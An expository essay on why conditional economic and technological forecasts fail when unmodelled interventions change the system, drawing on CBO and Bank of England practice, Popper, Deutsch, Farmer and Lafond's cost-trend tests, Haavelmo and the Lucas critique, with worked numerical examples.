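# Limits of conditional forecasts when unmodelled interventions change the system being predicted

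## What does a conditional forecast say, and what does it leave out?

A conditional forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely something is to happen, if a condition holds. For example, inflation will be 2% next year if the price of oil stays where it is. An unconditional forecast takes all possible circumstances into account, including the chance that the price of oil changes. Many of the figures that governments and central banks publish are conditional, and the usual condition is some version of nobody intervening.

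The holding condition is the assumption, stated or not, that policies, behaviour and outside circumstances stay as the forecast supposes. An intervention is an action that changes how the system works or sets one of its variables from outside, such as a new tax, a lockdown or a cut in interest rates. An intervention is unmodelled when the forecaster's model neither represents it nor gives it a probability. The forecast can then be badly wrong even if every calculation behind it was right.

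Practitioners use three other common terms loosely. A projection is a conditional forecast, often one whose author does not claim that the condition will hold. A baseline is a projection used as the reference for measuring the effect of a change. A scenario is a described course of events used as the condition of a forecast, with or without an assigned probability.

### Two official examples

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for the US Congress, regularly publishes a baseline showing what the federal budget and the economy would look like over ten years if tax and spending laws generally stayed the same. In February 2026, it projected a deficit of $1.9 trillion for the fiscal year and a rise in federal debt from 101% of GDP to 120% in 2036 (CBO, 2026). The economic forecast assumes trade policy as of 20 November 2025 and laws as of 3 December, while the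 budget figures include laws up to 14 January 2026.

CBO can project spending and revenue under current law without believing that Congress will pass no tax law for a decade. It uses this condition because, as its *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, it measures the cost of a proposed bill against spending and revenue under current law. If the baseline already included the bills that CBO expected to pass, those bills would appear to cost nothing.

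Under this convention, the baseline goes out of date quickly. Between January 2025 and February 2026, a tax and spending act added $4.7 trillion to the deficits that CBO projected, action on immigration added $0.5 trillion, and higher tariffs subtracted $3.0 trillion. The net revision for 2026 to 2035 was $1.4 trillion, or 6%. Anyone who compared only the totals would see a modest error and overlook two policy changes, each more than twice that size, that moved deficits in opposite directions.

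CBO's "current law" baseline also doesn't follow current law exactly. The law requires across-the-board cuts once the Social Security retirement fund runs out of money, which CBO expects in 2032, but the baseline assumes the spending continues (Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, *CBO Releases February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook*, 2026). A companion analysis by the Committee (2026) projected that debt in 2036 would be 131% of GDP instead of 120% if the courts struck down certain tariffs and Congress extended expiring tax provisions and revived lapsed health insurance subsidies.

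The Bank of England faces a harder problem because it controls one of the conditions in its own forecasts. Inflation two years out depends on the interest rate that the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee sets in the meantime, so the Bank's forecasters must assume what the committee will do. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, compares the options. A constant rate is simple, but it is least realistic in turbulent periods, when people most need the forecast. The path that financial markets expect, which the Bank uses, has often been wrong. A third option is to generate the rate path within the model, based on the central bank's usual responses to the economy. Coroneo calls such forecasts unconditional, but they are unconditional only with respect to the interest rate, because the forecaster may still take oil prices or government spending as given.

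*Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) lists many conditions behind the Bank's forecasts, including market paths for interest rates and for oil and gas, announced government plans for tax and spending, and official population projections. These conditions have changed over time. Until August 2004 the Bank assumed its own interest rate would stay constant. For oil and gas it used forward market prices until August 2019, then a random-walk assumption (roughly, that the latest price persists) until November 2022, then forward prices again. Inflation forecasts from different years may therefore rest on different conditions. The committee also need not believe the market paths, so the published projection can differ from what its members think most likely, as the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) acknowledges.

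### "Other things equal" and "nothing else intervenes"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes two assumptions that *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal", can express. A comparative clause compares two states of a system that differ in only one factor. William Petty, probably the first to use the phrase in an English publication, reasoned this way in 1662 when he argued that if new mines yield two ounces of silver for the labour that used to yield one, a bushel of corn that cost five shillings will cost ten, other things equal. An exclusive clause requires that disturbing factors be absent. For example, planets have elliptical orbits provided that no appreciable force except the sun's acts on them, and it would not be enough for the other forces to be constant.

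One of CBO's two main products, the estimated cost of a bill, is a comparative forecast of the difference between a future with the bill and a future without it. A recession that affects both futures equally may leave that difference roughly unchanged. The other product, the baseline, is an exclusive forecast, so a recession or a new law directly makes it less accurate. A forecaster can therefore predict differences well but levels poorly, and a good record on one is weak evidence of skill at the other.

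The two clauses also differ in how testable they are. A randomised experiment can check a comparative claim, because random assignment spreads other factors, including unknown ones, evenly across the two groups. The claim about 2036 can't be tested this way, because 2036 will happen only once and no experimenter can keep the disturbances out of it.

An exclusive clause is better when it is definite, meaning that it lists the disturbances it rules out. "Laws in place as of 14 January 2026" comes close to this. An indefinite clause, such as "barring surprises", rules out anything that might disturb the outcome. Many generalisations allow only an indefinite clause, since no finite list of exceptions would make a claim like "birds can fly" strictly true. Indefinite clauses present a dilemma familiar to philosophers of science. The claim is false without the clause, because exceptions occur, but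 adding the clause risks making the claim mean only that something will happen unless it doesn't.

### Scoring a forecast whose condition failed

A conditional forecast has the form "if S, then Y". If S holds, the forecaster earns some credit if Y happens and some blame if it doesn't. If S does not hold, neither outcome confirms or refutes the forecast, because the forecaster made no claim about that case.

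The condition "other things equal" gives forecasters a standing excuse. If an analyst predicts that house prices will rise, other things equal, and they fall, the analyst can always point to something that was not equal. Some philosophers have tried to limit this excuse by treating such a claim as a promise to name the interfering factor if the prediction fails. But that promise is easy to keep. Northcott's *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* gives the example of a rise in the dollar, which an economist can afterwards plausibly attribute to interest-rate expectations, good manufacturing data, political trouble abroad or profit-taking by traders. Few people predict the rise beforehand, which is why a successful prediction is much better than a successful explanation for discriminating between theories. For the same reason, a failed condition excuses a forecaster only if the forecaster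 stated it in advance and other people can check whether it held.

Some critics hold that nobody can test conditional predictions. Symons and Boschetti (2012), in *How Computational Models Predict the Behavior of Complex Systems*, reply that every science except fundamental physics makes predictions that depend on such conditions, and that a model is useful because it rules out some possible futures for people who have to act. They add that people should change or discard a model that does not improve their decisions. That seems right as a standard for judging a model over many uses, but it does not settle how to score a single forecast after its condition has failed.

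UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. To see how much of the error came from the assumptions behind the forecasts, Bank staff compared the assumed paths of interest rates, the exchange rate, energy prices and fiscal policy with the actual ones, and ran the differences through the models used for the August 2021 forecast. They estimated that the rise in energy prices, much of it after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, explains about half of the error, and that other global factors explain most of the rest. In *Central reservations*, a speech given in June 2026, Alan Taylor of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee argues that conditional forecasts are always "what-if" exercises, and that blaming the Bank for not knowing the future price of gas judges its forecasts by the wrong standard (Taylor, 2026).

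The defence is mostly fair, with two reservations. The re-run relies on the same models that are under examination. For global export prices, the staff also added an effect beyond what the models implied, after studying what had contributed to inflation in that episode, so the defence rests partly on judgement made with hindsight. The method can also reveal faults in the forecasts. Energy and global prices could not fully account for the persistence of inflation after 2022, when the Bank of England's medium-term forecasts for prices and wages were repeatedly too low. The Bank acknowledges that wage and price setting may have changed.

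Setting aside the cases in which the condition failed creates another problem. Conditions tend to fail in turbulent times, so a record built only from the cases in which they held will probably make the forecaster look more accurate than they are.

### From a conditional to an unconditional forecast

In February 2026, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) forecast that inflation would fall back to around the 2% target from April because of energy prices. After the Iran war began, the April edition of the *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) described the outlook for energy prices as highly uncertain and gave three scenarios instead of a central forecast. In the mildest, inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year, according to Reuters (2026). Taylor supported scenarios but noted that they cannot supply a baseline probability distribution. A household deciding on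 a mortgage wants to know how likely high inflation is, and the three scenarios don't provide that likelihood until someone assigns a probability to each.

The rule for attaching the weights is the law of total probability. Let S be the event that the holding condition holds, and Y the event of interest. Y can come about together with S or without it, and the two routes exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

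P(Y) = P(Y|S)P(S) + P(Y|not S)(1 − P(S))

Here P(Y|S) is the probability of Y given that S turns out to hold, which may differ from the probability of Y if somebody makes S hold. Suppose a model gives P(Y|S) = 0.8, S has a 0.7 chance of holding, and Y has a 0.2 chance if S fails. Then P(Y) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Quoting 0.8 as the plain probability of Y overstates it by 18 percentage points, even if the model is correct. Anyone who quotes 0.8 without the condition is assuming either that S is certain or that S makes no difference to Y.

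The hardest term to estimate is usually P(Y|not S). "Not S" covers everything that might break the condition, including events that nobody has listed (the share of probability reserved for those is the catch-all), and the forecaster's model may provide no information about Y when the condition fails. If P(Y|not S) is entirely unknown, it can be anything from 0 to 1, so the unconditional probability P(Y) can lie anywhere from 0.56 to 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86.

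The width of that range is 1 − P(S), here 0.3, whatever the value of P(Y|S). Better modelling of what happens when the condition holds may move the range but cannot narrow it. Narrowing it requires either a higher probability that the condition holds or some knowledge of what happens when it fails.

### Why conditions fail, and how fast

Four things can break a holding condition. The first is new knowledge. CBO expects generative AI to speed up productivity growth as more firms adopt it, but the size of the effect depends partly on methods that nobody has yet devised. The second is a change in policy or behaviour, as with the tax act and the tariffs. The third is that people may react to the forecast itself. *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* (Hendry and Mizon, 2002) describes a paradox in which a forecast induces a policy change that the forecaster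 could then have used to improve the forecast. The fourth is outside events, such as wars and epidemics.

One episode can involve several of these. Covid-19 was an outside event, but much of its economic effect came through the lockdowns and stimulus spending that governments introduced in response. Coroneo also lists late and revised data among the reasons economic forecasts fail. This is a different problem, because it makes the forecaster wrong about the present, before any of the forecast's conditions has failed.

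How much this matters depends on the system and the time span. An astronomer can list and compute the forces on a planet, and nothing people do will noticeably shift its orbit within a century. Next year's inflation does depend on what people do, since a central bank committee meets several times a year to decide how to influence it. Northcott describes economies as open, meaning that influences from outside the model constantly reach them, and cites evidence that GDP forecasts more than 18 months ahead do no better than assuming today's growth rate will continue.

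Longer horizons weaken the forecast by lowering P(S), the probability that the condition still holds. In an illustrative case, the condition has a 0.9 probability of surviving each year, independently of other years, P(Y|S) stays at 0.8, and P(Y|not S) is unknown.

| Years ahead | P(S) | Lowest possible P(Y) | Highest possible P(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
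| 10 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.93 |

The conditional forecast is a fair guide to what will happen at one year but a poor one at ten, even though the model is just as good. Coarser claims can hold for longer. Symons and Boschetti note that detailed weather forecasts are unreliable beyond five or six days, yet anyone can be confident that the pipes in El Paso will not freeze in August. The ten-year budget baseline can't be relied on in the same way, because five congressional elections fall within its span and each new Congress can rewrite the laws on which the projection depends.

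## Can interventions that depend on future knowledge be foreseen?

Some interventions are hard to list because nobody yet knows how to carry them out. An energy forecaster in 1900 could not have named a nuclear power station, whereas a budget forecaster in January 2025 could have named new tariffs as a possible change to the baseline without knowing how large they would be. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends on discoveries, which nobody can predict.

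### Popper's argument

Popper made the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant an approach to social science that takes historical prediction as its main aim and hopes to achieve it by finding the laws or trends behind events, as *revisiting popper* (2009) quotes him. Marxism was his best-known target. He thought that his earlier work had shown historicism to be a poor method, and he now claimed to have refuted it on strictly logical grounds. A blog post that quotes the preface at length, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, gives the steps:

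1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for historical prediction.
5. So historicism has a misconceived aim, and it collapses.

Few people would dispute that knowledge shapes history, so Popper's argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow. His short defence was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, a chemist who could state next year's discovery and the reasons for believing it would already have made it.

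Popper accepted that this was not a proof. He said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and he eventually published that proof in *The Open Universe* (1982). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded from this that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. He needs this extension to whole societies because one laboratory might well predict another's findings, but a society has no outside predictor to consult.

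Even if both premises are true, Popper's argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Popper acknowledged this limit and wrote that economists can still test their theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. One of his examples was that a shortage of goods, combined with price controls and weak punishment, will produce a black market.

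Popper thought that science mostly produces conditional predictions. An astronomer's seemingly unconditional forecast of an eclipse combines a conditional prediction with a statement that its conditions hold. Popper thought this works over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system qualifies because vast empty space surrounds it and its motions repeat. Societies affect one another and don't repeat themselves in the same way, so he called long-range unconditional forecasts about them prophecies. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of historical change, makes a similar distinction. He uses predictions to test theories of how societies change, and says he does not try to forecast unconditionally what will happen.

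### Laws and trends

Popper also accused historicists of confusing laws with trends. A law holds universally. For example, every thread of a certain kind breaks under more than a certain weight. A trend is something that happened in a particular place over a particular period, and it continues only while the conditions that produced it last.

Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces an example Popper took from Marx, the tendency of a society to accumulate machinery and other means of production. Popper pointed out that nobody should expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He called a trend that supposedly depends on no conditions an "absolute trend", and blamed the belief in such trends on a failure to imagine what could end them.

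A trend can still be useful to a forecaster, and Popper did not deny this. But a forecast based on a trend has a holding condition, which is usually indefinite because the forecaster doesn't know everything that keeps the trend going. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, makes this point about weather and population forecasts, which assume that certain initial conditions persist.

*Historical Laws*, a review of Popper's book, objected that it was often impossible to tell who had held the views he attacked. That may be a fair criticism of his history of ideas, but his warning about trends applies to anyone who extends a trend line, including people who have never believed in laws of history.

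### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, restated the argument in an interview with Walker in *Against Bayesianism*. Deutsch imagines someone in 1900 trying to forecast energy production. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know it could be a source of power, so the forecast would have left out nuclear energy.

Suppose this forecaster had been told that nuclear power was coming. The forecaster might have concluded that people would burn much less fossil fuel after the middle of the twentieth century, and that carbon dioxide would therefore not build up in the atmosphere. This would also have been wrong. In Deutsch's account, an environmental movement stigmatised nuclear energy, and nobody in 1900 knew that would happen either. The forecaster therefore has to foresee both an invention and what people will come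 to think of it. Deutsch counts moral and political ideas, including mistaken ones, as part of the knowledge that nobody can predict.

Deutsch's other example is the orbit of Mars. Astronomers can predict it far ahead, but only if nothing intervenes, and in a thousand or a million years people might know how to move the planet and want to. He still sees some use in the forecast, because there is a good explanation of why people are unlikely to affect Mars soon. Doing so would take extreme changes in the human condition. By contrast, the best explanations of the Earth's atmosphere imply that human knowledge already affects it and will affect it more.

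Deutsch uses this to distinguish prediction from prophecy. A legitimate prediction follows from a good explanation, which is one that is hard to change while still accounting for the facts, and whose rivals have failed under criticism. The prediction may still be false. A prophecy isn't derived from such an explanation, however confident the prophet is.

The test is useful but hard to apply, as Deutsch's own examples show. Walker reminded him that he had written in *The Beginning of Infinity* about humans achieving immortality within a few lifetimes. Deutsch answered that if he had put a date on it, it was a prophecy and he should not have written it that way, but that he could defend the claim that no known law of physics limits the human lifespan. He also praised the book *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* for explaining why the Soviet system could not last, and said that its date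 was only five years out, although the Soviet Union was dissolved in 1991, seven years after the date in the title. A good explanation may support the claim that something can happen, or even that it will, and still give a poor estimate of when.

Deutsch also objects to assigning probabilities to outcomes that depend on future knowledge. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. When asked whether people should use such figures to set priorities, Deutsch said "absolutely not". He thinks a probability is legitimate only when it comes from a good explanation of the process behind the event, as with a shuffled pack of cards. On this view, astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, but nobody can calculate it for an object from another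 part of the galaxy.

Walker connected this to the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, people can consider all the possibilities before they act, while in a large world they have to deal with some of them as they arise. Savage thought the usual theory of rational choice, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability, made sense only in small worlds.

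The objection is strongest against false precision. If nobody can list the possible outcomes, a figure such as one in six can't come from counting them, and readers may take it for more than one person's judgement. But people still have to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster, and in deciding they treat it as more or less likely. Deutsch recommends acting on the best explanation, which is good advice when its rivals have been refuted but less helpful for dividing a budget between several dangers that nobody can rule out. Deutsch himself wants research into spacecraft that could deflect objects coming from unexpected directions, although he says nobody can know how likely those objects are.

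### What does the argument leave open?

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim about future knowledge is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his students they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know answers they don't know. The professor's reason is true by definition, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer.

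According to the article, unforeseen discoveries will probably continue, since there have already been so many. This is an extrapolation from past experience, and Popper did not think such extrapolations could prove anything. The claim that future knowledge will upset forecasts therefore rests partly on a trend. That trend is very reliable, but anyone who uses it to predict further discoveries has already accepted that some facts about the growth of knowledge are predictable.

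Popper's argument is most convincing about the content of a discovery, since nobody can have the full theory of a reactor before somebody has worked it out. It is much less convincing about whether some general kind of discovery will occur, how quickly a field will advance, or how the advances will affect prices. Mises Wire mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to build one. A forecast that solar panels will cost half as much in seven years doesn't need to describe the improvements that will make them cheaper, just as an insurer can forecast the number of house fires without knowing which houses will burn. We can use past data to check whether such forecasts succeed.

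### Fifty-three technologies

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests forecasts of the costs of technologies ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and beer. It starts with 66 technologies and keeps the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, it uses only the costs up to a past date to forecast later costs, then compares the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

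The forecasting method is a version of Moore's law, which originally described the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Let *y* be the logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year, *y* changes by an average of μ, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last *m* yearly changes and assumes that costs will keep changing at that rate.

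A forecast made τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which adds τ*K*² to the expected squared error. The estimate of μ is also somewhat wrong because it comes from only *m* observations. Its variance is *K*²/*m*, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². Together these give

expected squared error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The forecaster also has to estimate *K*, which multiplies the normalised error by a constant but doesn't change how it grows with time. In their main test, Farmer and Lafond set *m* to 5, which gives these values:

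| Years ahead | New shocks (τ) | Wrong trend (τ²/5) | Total | Typical error, compared with one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 times |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 5.0 times |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 9.1 times |

For forecasts more than five years ahead, most of the expected squared error comes from misjudging the trend, and at 20 years the share is four-fifths. A longer record of past costs helps, and Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they raised *m* to 16.

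The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond got a good match by allowing part of each year's shock to carry over into the next. They chose the size of this carry-over to fit the errors, so the match is not an independent test of the model, though a single value still worked for nearly all the horizons. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than predicted in the longer forecasts. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and there were fewer data beyond that.

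For solar panels, they used 33 years of data, in which prices fell by about 10% a year. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level of $0.82 per watt. Their parameters imply a median price of about $0.15 in 2030, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.13. They checked the width of this range against past forecast errors across all the technologies.

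This is good evidence that the effects of discovery can be partly predictable. Many of the cost reductions came from improvements that nobody could have described at the time of the forecast, and the method uses no information about them. It also counts against Deutsch's test, because Farmer and Lafond produced probabilities that matched the record fairly well without explaining why costs fall at such different rates in different technologies. They say that a causal theory would probably improve their forecasts. Deutsch could reply that frequencies are usually misleading unless an explanation supports them, but the forecasts' record is evidence against that general suspicion in this case.

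### The conditions behind the cost trends

Popper's point about conditions still applies to these trends. Costs fall because firms keep investing, researchers keep looking for improvements and governments let people use the results, and any of this could change. Farmer and Lafond's data include several structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the trend, and their results include the errors from those breaks. They argue that such breaks were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting.

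That claim is about the average over their sample, and there is reason to think the sample makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving. A forecaster in the past would not have had that record, and might have included technologies that later stopped getting cheaper. One of the 13 technologies they excluded was nuclear electricity, whose cost generally rose, by a factor of two or three over the period they chart. For several decades, expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond note that making nuclear power safer raised its price, so its cost depended partly on how much safety society demanded. This also complicates Deutsch's account, because rising costs as well as stigma may have held nuclear power back.

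The period covered matters too. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or materials such as aluminium, and much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Those records end just before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the price of the chemical industry's main raw material. Farmer and Lafond found similar results when they removed half the technologies at random, but that doesn't test for a gap that most of the sample shares. Other flaws in the data make the forecasts look worse. For example, the recorded prices of television sets don't account for their large improvements in quality. Farmer and Lafond think that cleaner data would improve the forecasts.

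Using a different trend doesn't remove the problem. Wright's law predicts a technology's cost from the total quantity produced so far instead of from the date. The follow-up study *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between their forecasts therefore adds little assurance, since an event that makes one forecast wrong usually makes the other wrong too.

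Costs may also be easier to predict than what people do with a technology. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production seemed to depart from exponential growth more systematically than cost does. They had tested error estimates for cost forecasts but not for production forecasts.

### The limit that remains

Popper's argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. Nobody can list every intervention that might break a holding condition, because some depend on knowledge nobody has yet. Such a system is open-ended, meaning that nobody can list all its possible future events and actions in advance. A forecaster can still estimate how fast costs will fall, or say that some new source of energy will probably appear within a century.

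Conditional forecasts become less reliable over longer periods, possibly faster than a constant yearly risk would suggest, because new knowledge gives people new ways to intervene. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a condition the forecast depends on has a 0.90 chance of holding through the first year, and that this yearly chance falls by one percentage point each year, to 0.81 in the tenth. The condition's chance of holding for all ten years is then 0.21, compared with 0.35 if the yearly chance had stayed at 0.90. A forecaster who estimated the risk from a past period with fewer interventions would underestimate it.

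The answer also depends on how much power people have over the system. Moving Mars by next year would take far more energy than anyone could apply, even with inventions nobody has thought of yet. Physical and economic limits can sometimes also restrict what future inventions could change on Earth. Farmer and Lafond report that fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal. If the price of coal stays flat and power stations burn it no more efficiently, future improvements in building and running them can cut the total cost by at most about 60%. This limit still depends on the price of coal, but people can state that condition and monitor it. Few such limits apply to a tax system or a country's choice of energy sources, which people can change a great deal within a few years.

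Greater power to intervene can make a system more predictable. The temperature of a heated room is easier to forecast than the weather outside because somebody keeps correcting it. When people agree on what they want and can get it, a forecaster may be able to predict the result without knowing how they will achieve it. But what people want also changes. Someone in 1900 who had foreseen nuclear reactors, and had assumed that everyone would welcome cheap and plentiful electricity, would still have been wrong about how many reactors people would choose to build.

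## Why do past relations fail when someone changes the system?

An intervention can make a forecast wrong even when the forecaster knows about it in advance. Forecasters usually estimate an intervention's effect from relations measured in past data, such as the one between interest rates and prices, and the intervention may alter those relations. Economists have worked on this problem since at least the 1930s, because governments want to know what a policy will do before they adopt it.

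### Autonomy

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used a car to explain the problem. Suppose somebody drives it on a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each position of the accelerator pedal. The record may be very accurate, and it is all a driver needs to hold a chosen speed on that road. But it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may become wrong as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo wrote that such a relation has little autonomy, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. It holds only while many other relations also hold, some of them temporary. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy, because each describes one part of the car whatever happens to the other parts.

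Haavelmo defined a relation's degree of autonomy by how many of an economy's plausible structures it holds in. A closely related term is invariance, which means that a relation stays the same under a given kind of intervention. For example, the link between pedal and speed is invariant to pressing the pedal harder but not to replacing the engine.

A relation can predict well for years without being autonomous, because nobody has changed the things it depends on. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, which is how much the factor contributed to the variation in a particular set of data. For example, a statistician studying car sales in years of steady fuel prices would find that fuel prices hardly mattered and would probably drop them from the model. If fuel prices later doubled, the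 model would seem to fail for no reason.

One of Haavelmo's examples, a simplified version of Knut Wicksell's theory of interest rates, shows that a relation in the data can even point the wrong way. In this model, prices rise when firms borrow more than savers deposit, and an interest rate above a certain "normal" level brings prices down by discouraging borrowing. Suppose the banks protect themselves by raising their rate whenever borrowing exceeds deposits. Then, with *k* and *c* as positive constants,

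change in prices = *k* × excess borrowing

change in the interest rate = *c* × excess borrowing

and so

change in prices = (*k*/*c*) × change in the interest rate

Prices and interest rates rise together in the data. An economist who relied on this pattern might advise the banks to raise their rate in order to raise prices, but holding the rate above normal would lower prices. The coefficient *k*/*c* stops applying when the banks adopt a different policy, because *c* describes how they behaved before the change.

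Haavelmo thought no formal method could show which equation would still hold after a policy change. To judge this, economists need to know, or at least guess sensibly, how the system works. Similarly, a conditional forecast based on what usually happens to prices when interest rates rise can differ greatly from a forecast of what happens when somebody decides to raise them.

### The Lucas critique

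The American economist Robert Lucas used this point to criticise the large statistical models that economists used to advise governments in the 1970s. Those models contained fixed parameters, estimated from past data, that described behaviour such as how much households spend out of their income and how much firms invest. To compare two policies, an economist kept the parameters the same and changed only the path of taxes or the money supply. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) made the objection now called the Lucas critique, which is that the parameters summarise people's decisions, and these depend on what people expect the government to do. If the government changes its policy rule, people change their decisions, and the parameters change with them.

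One of his examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of tax policies on the assumption that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments often intend such a credit to be temporary, so that firms will bring purchases forward. In Lucas's model, the boost to the amount of capital that firms want is proportional to

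1 + *r* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − *δ*)

Here *r* is the cost of capital, *δ* is the yearly depreciation of equipment, *p* is the chance that a credit now in force continues next year, and *q* is the chance that the government introduces one next year if there is none now. Lucas set *r* at 0.14 and *δ* at 0.15. For a credit that nobody expected and everyone thinks permanent (*q* = 0, *p* = 1), the expression equals 0.29. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one (*q* = 0.2, *p* = 0), it equals 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. The model assumes that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a somewhat smaller ratio with more realistic delays. Even so, an economist who correctly estimated the response to permanent credits could underestimate the response to a temporary one by a factor of several.

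The critique's best-known target is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many models in the 1970s implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Suppose that unemployment actually depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

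As long as everyone expects 2% inflation, this is the same as unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. An economist who cannot observe expectations will find that this simpler equation fits the data well. If the government raises inflation from 2% to 6%, the equation implies that unemployment will fall from 5% to 3%.

The actual result depends on how quickly people adjust their expectations. In the table below, they expect 2% in the first year, and each year they close half the gap between their expectation and the actual 6%.

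| Year | Expected inflation | Unexpected inflation | Actual unemployment | Forecast from the old relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4 points | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 2 points | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 5% | 1 point | 4.5% | 3% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.5 points | 4.75% | 3% |
| Eventually | 6% | 0 | 5% | 3% |

Once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% and only the higher inflation remains. The slope of the relation was right throughout, but its constant term, which depended on the old expectation, moved from 6 to 8. The forecast was exactly right in the first year, when the government would have been checking whether the policy worked. Similarly, Lucas observed that statistical Phillips curves roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation of his own time, but not the unfavourable shift that followed.

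The slope can change too. In Lucas's version, a seller sees the price of its own product rise and has to guess whether demand for the product has grown or all prices are rising. It produces more only to the extent that it suspects demand has grown. The response is proportional to *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²), where *τ*² is the variance of relative prices and *σ*² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 1/2. If erratic policy, such as repeated inflation surprises, makes *σ*² four times as large, the fraction drops to 1/5, and a surprise of the same size raises output by 60% less.

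Lucas accepted that these models could forecast the short term well. People usually adapt slowly, and forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, so the models tracked the next few quarters quite well. He argued that this success is almost no evidence of how well the same models compare policies. Even short-term forecasts can fail, for example when the government announces a tax surcharge as temporary, which can immediately change how much of their income people spend.

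Lucas also thought economists could forecast the effects of some policies. If a government adopts a rule that people understand, an economist may be able to work out how they will adapt to it. The effects of a series of unannounced decisions are much harder to forecast, because nobody can tell how people will interpret them. So a conditional forecast about a policy is incomplete unless it states what people believe about the policy, including how long they think it will last.

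### What a shift in the average does to a forecast

People adapting to policy is only one cause of structural breaks. Wars, financial crises and new technologies can also permanently change the average value of something, and the resulting forecast error is easy to calculate in a simple model. Let *y*(*t*) be inflation in period *t*, which fluctuates around a mean *μ*:

*y*(*t*) = *μ* + *ρ*(*y*(*t*−1) − *μ*) + *ε*(*t*)

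The number *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of a deviation from the mean that carries over into the next period, and *ε*(*t*) is a random shock that averages zero. A forecaster who knows *μ* and *ρ* predicts *μ* + *ρ*(*y*(*t*−1) − *μ*).

Now suppose the mean shifts to *μ*\* and the forecaster doesn't notice. Inflation follows

*y*(*t*) = *μ*\* + *ρ*(*y*(*t*−1) − *μ*\*) + *ε*(*t*)

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome removes *y*(*t*−1), because it appears in both with the same weight:

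forecast error = *μ*\* − *μ* − *ρμ*\* + *ρμ* + *ε*(*t*) = (1 − *ρ*)(*μ*\* − *μ*) + *ε*(*t*)

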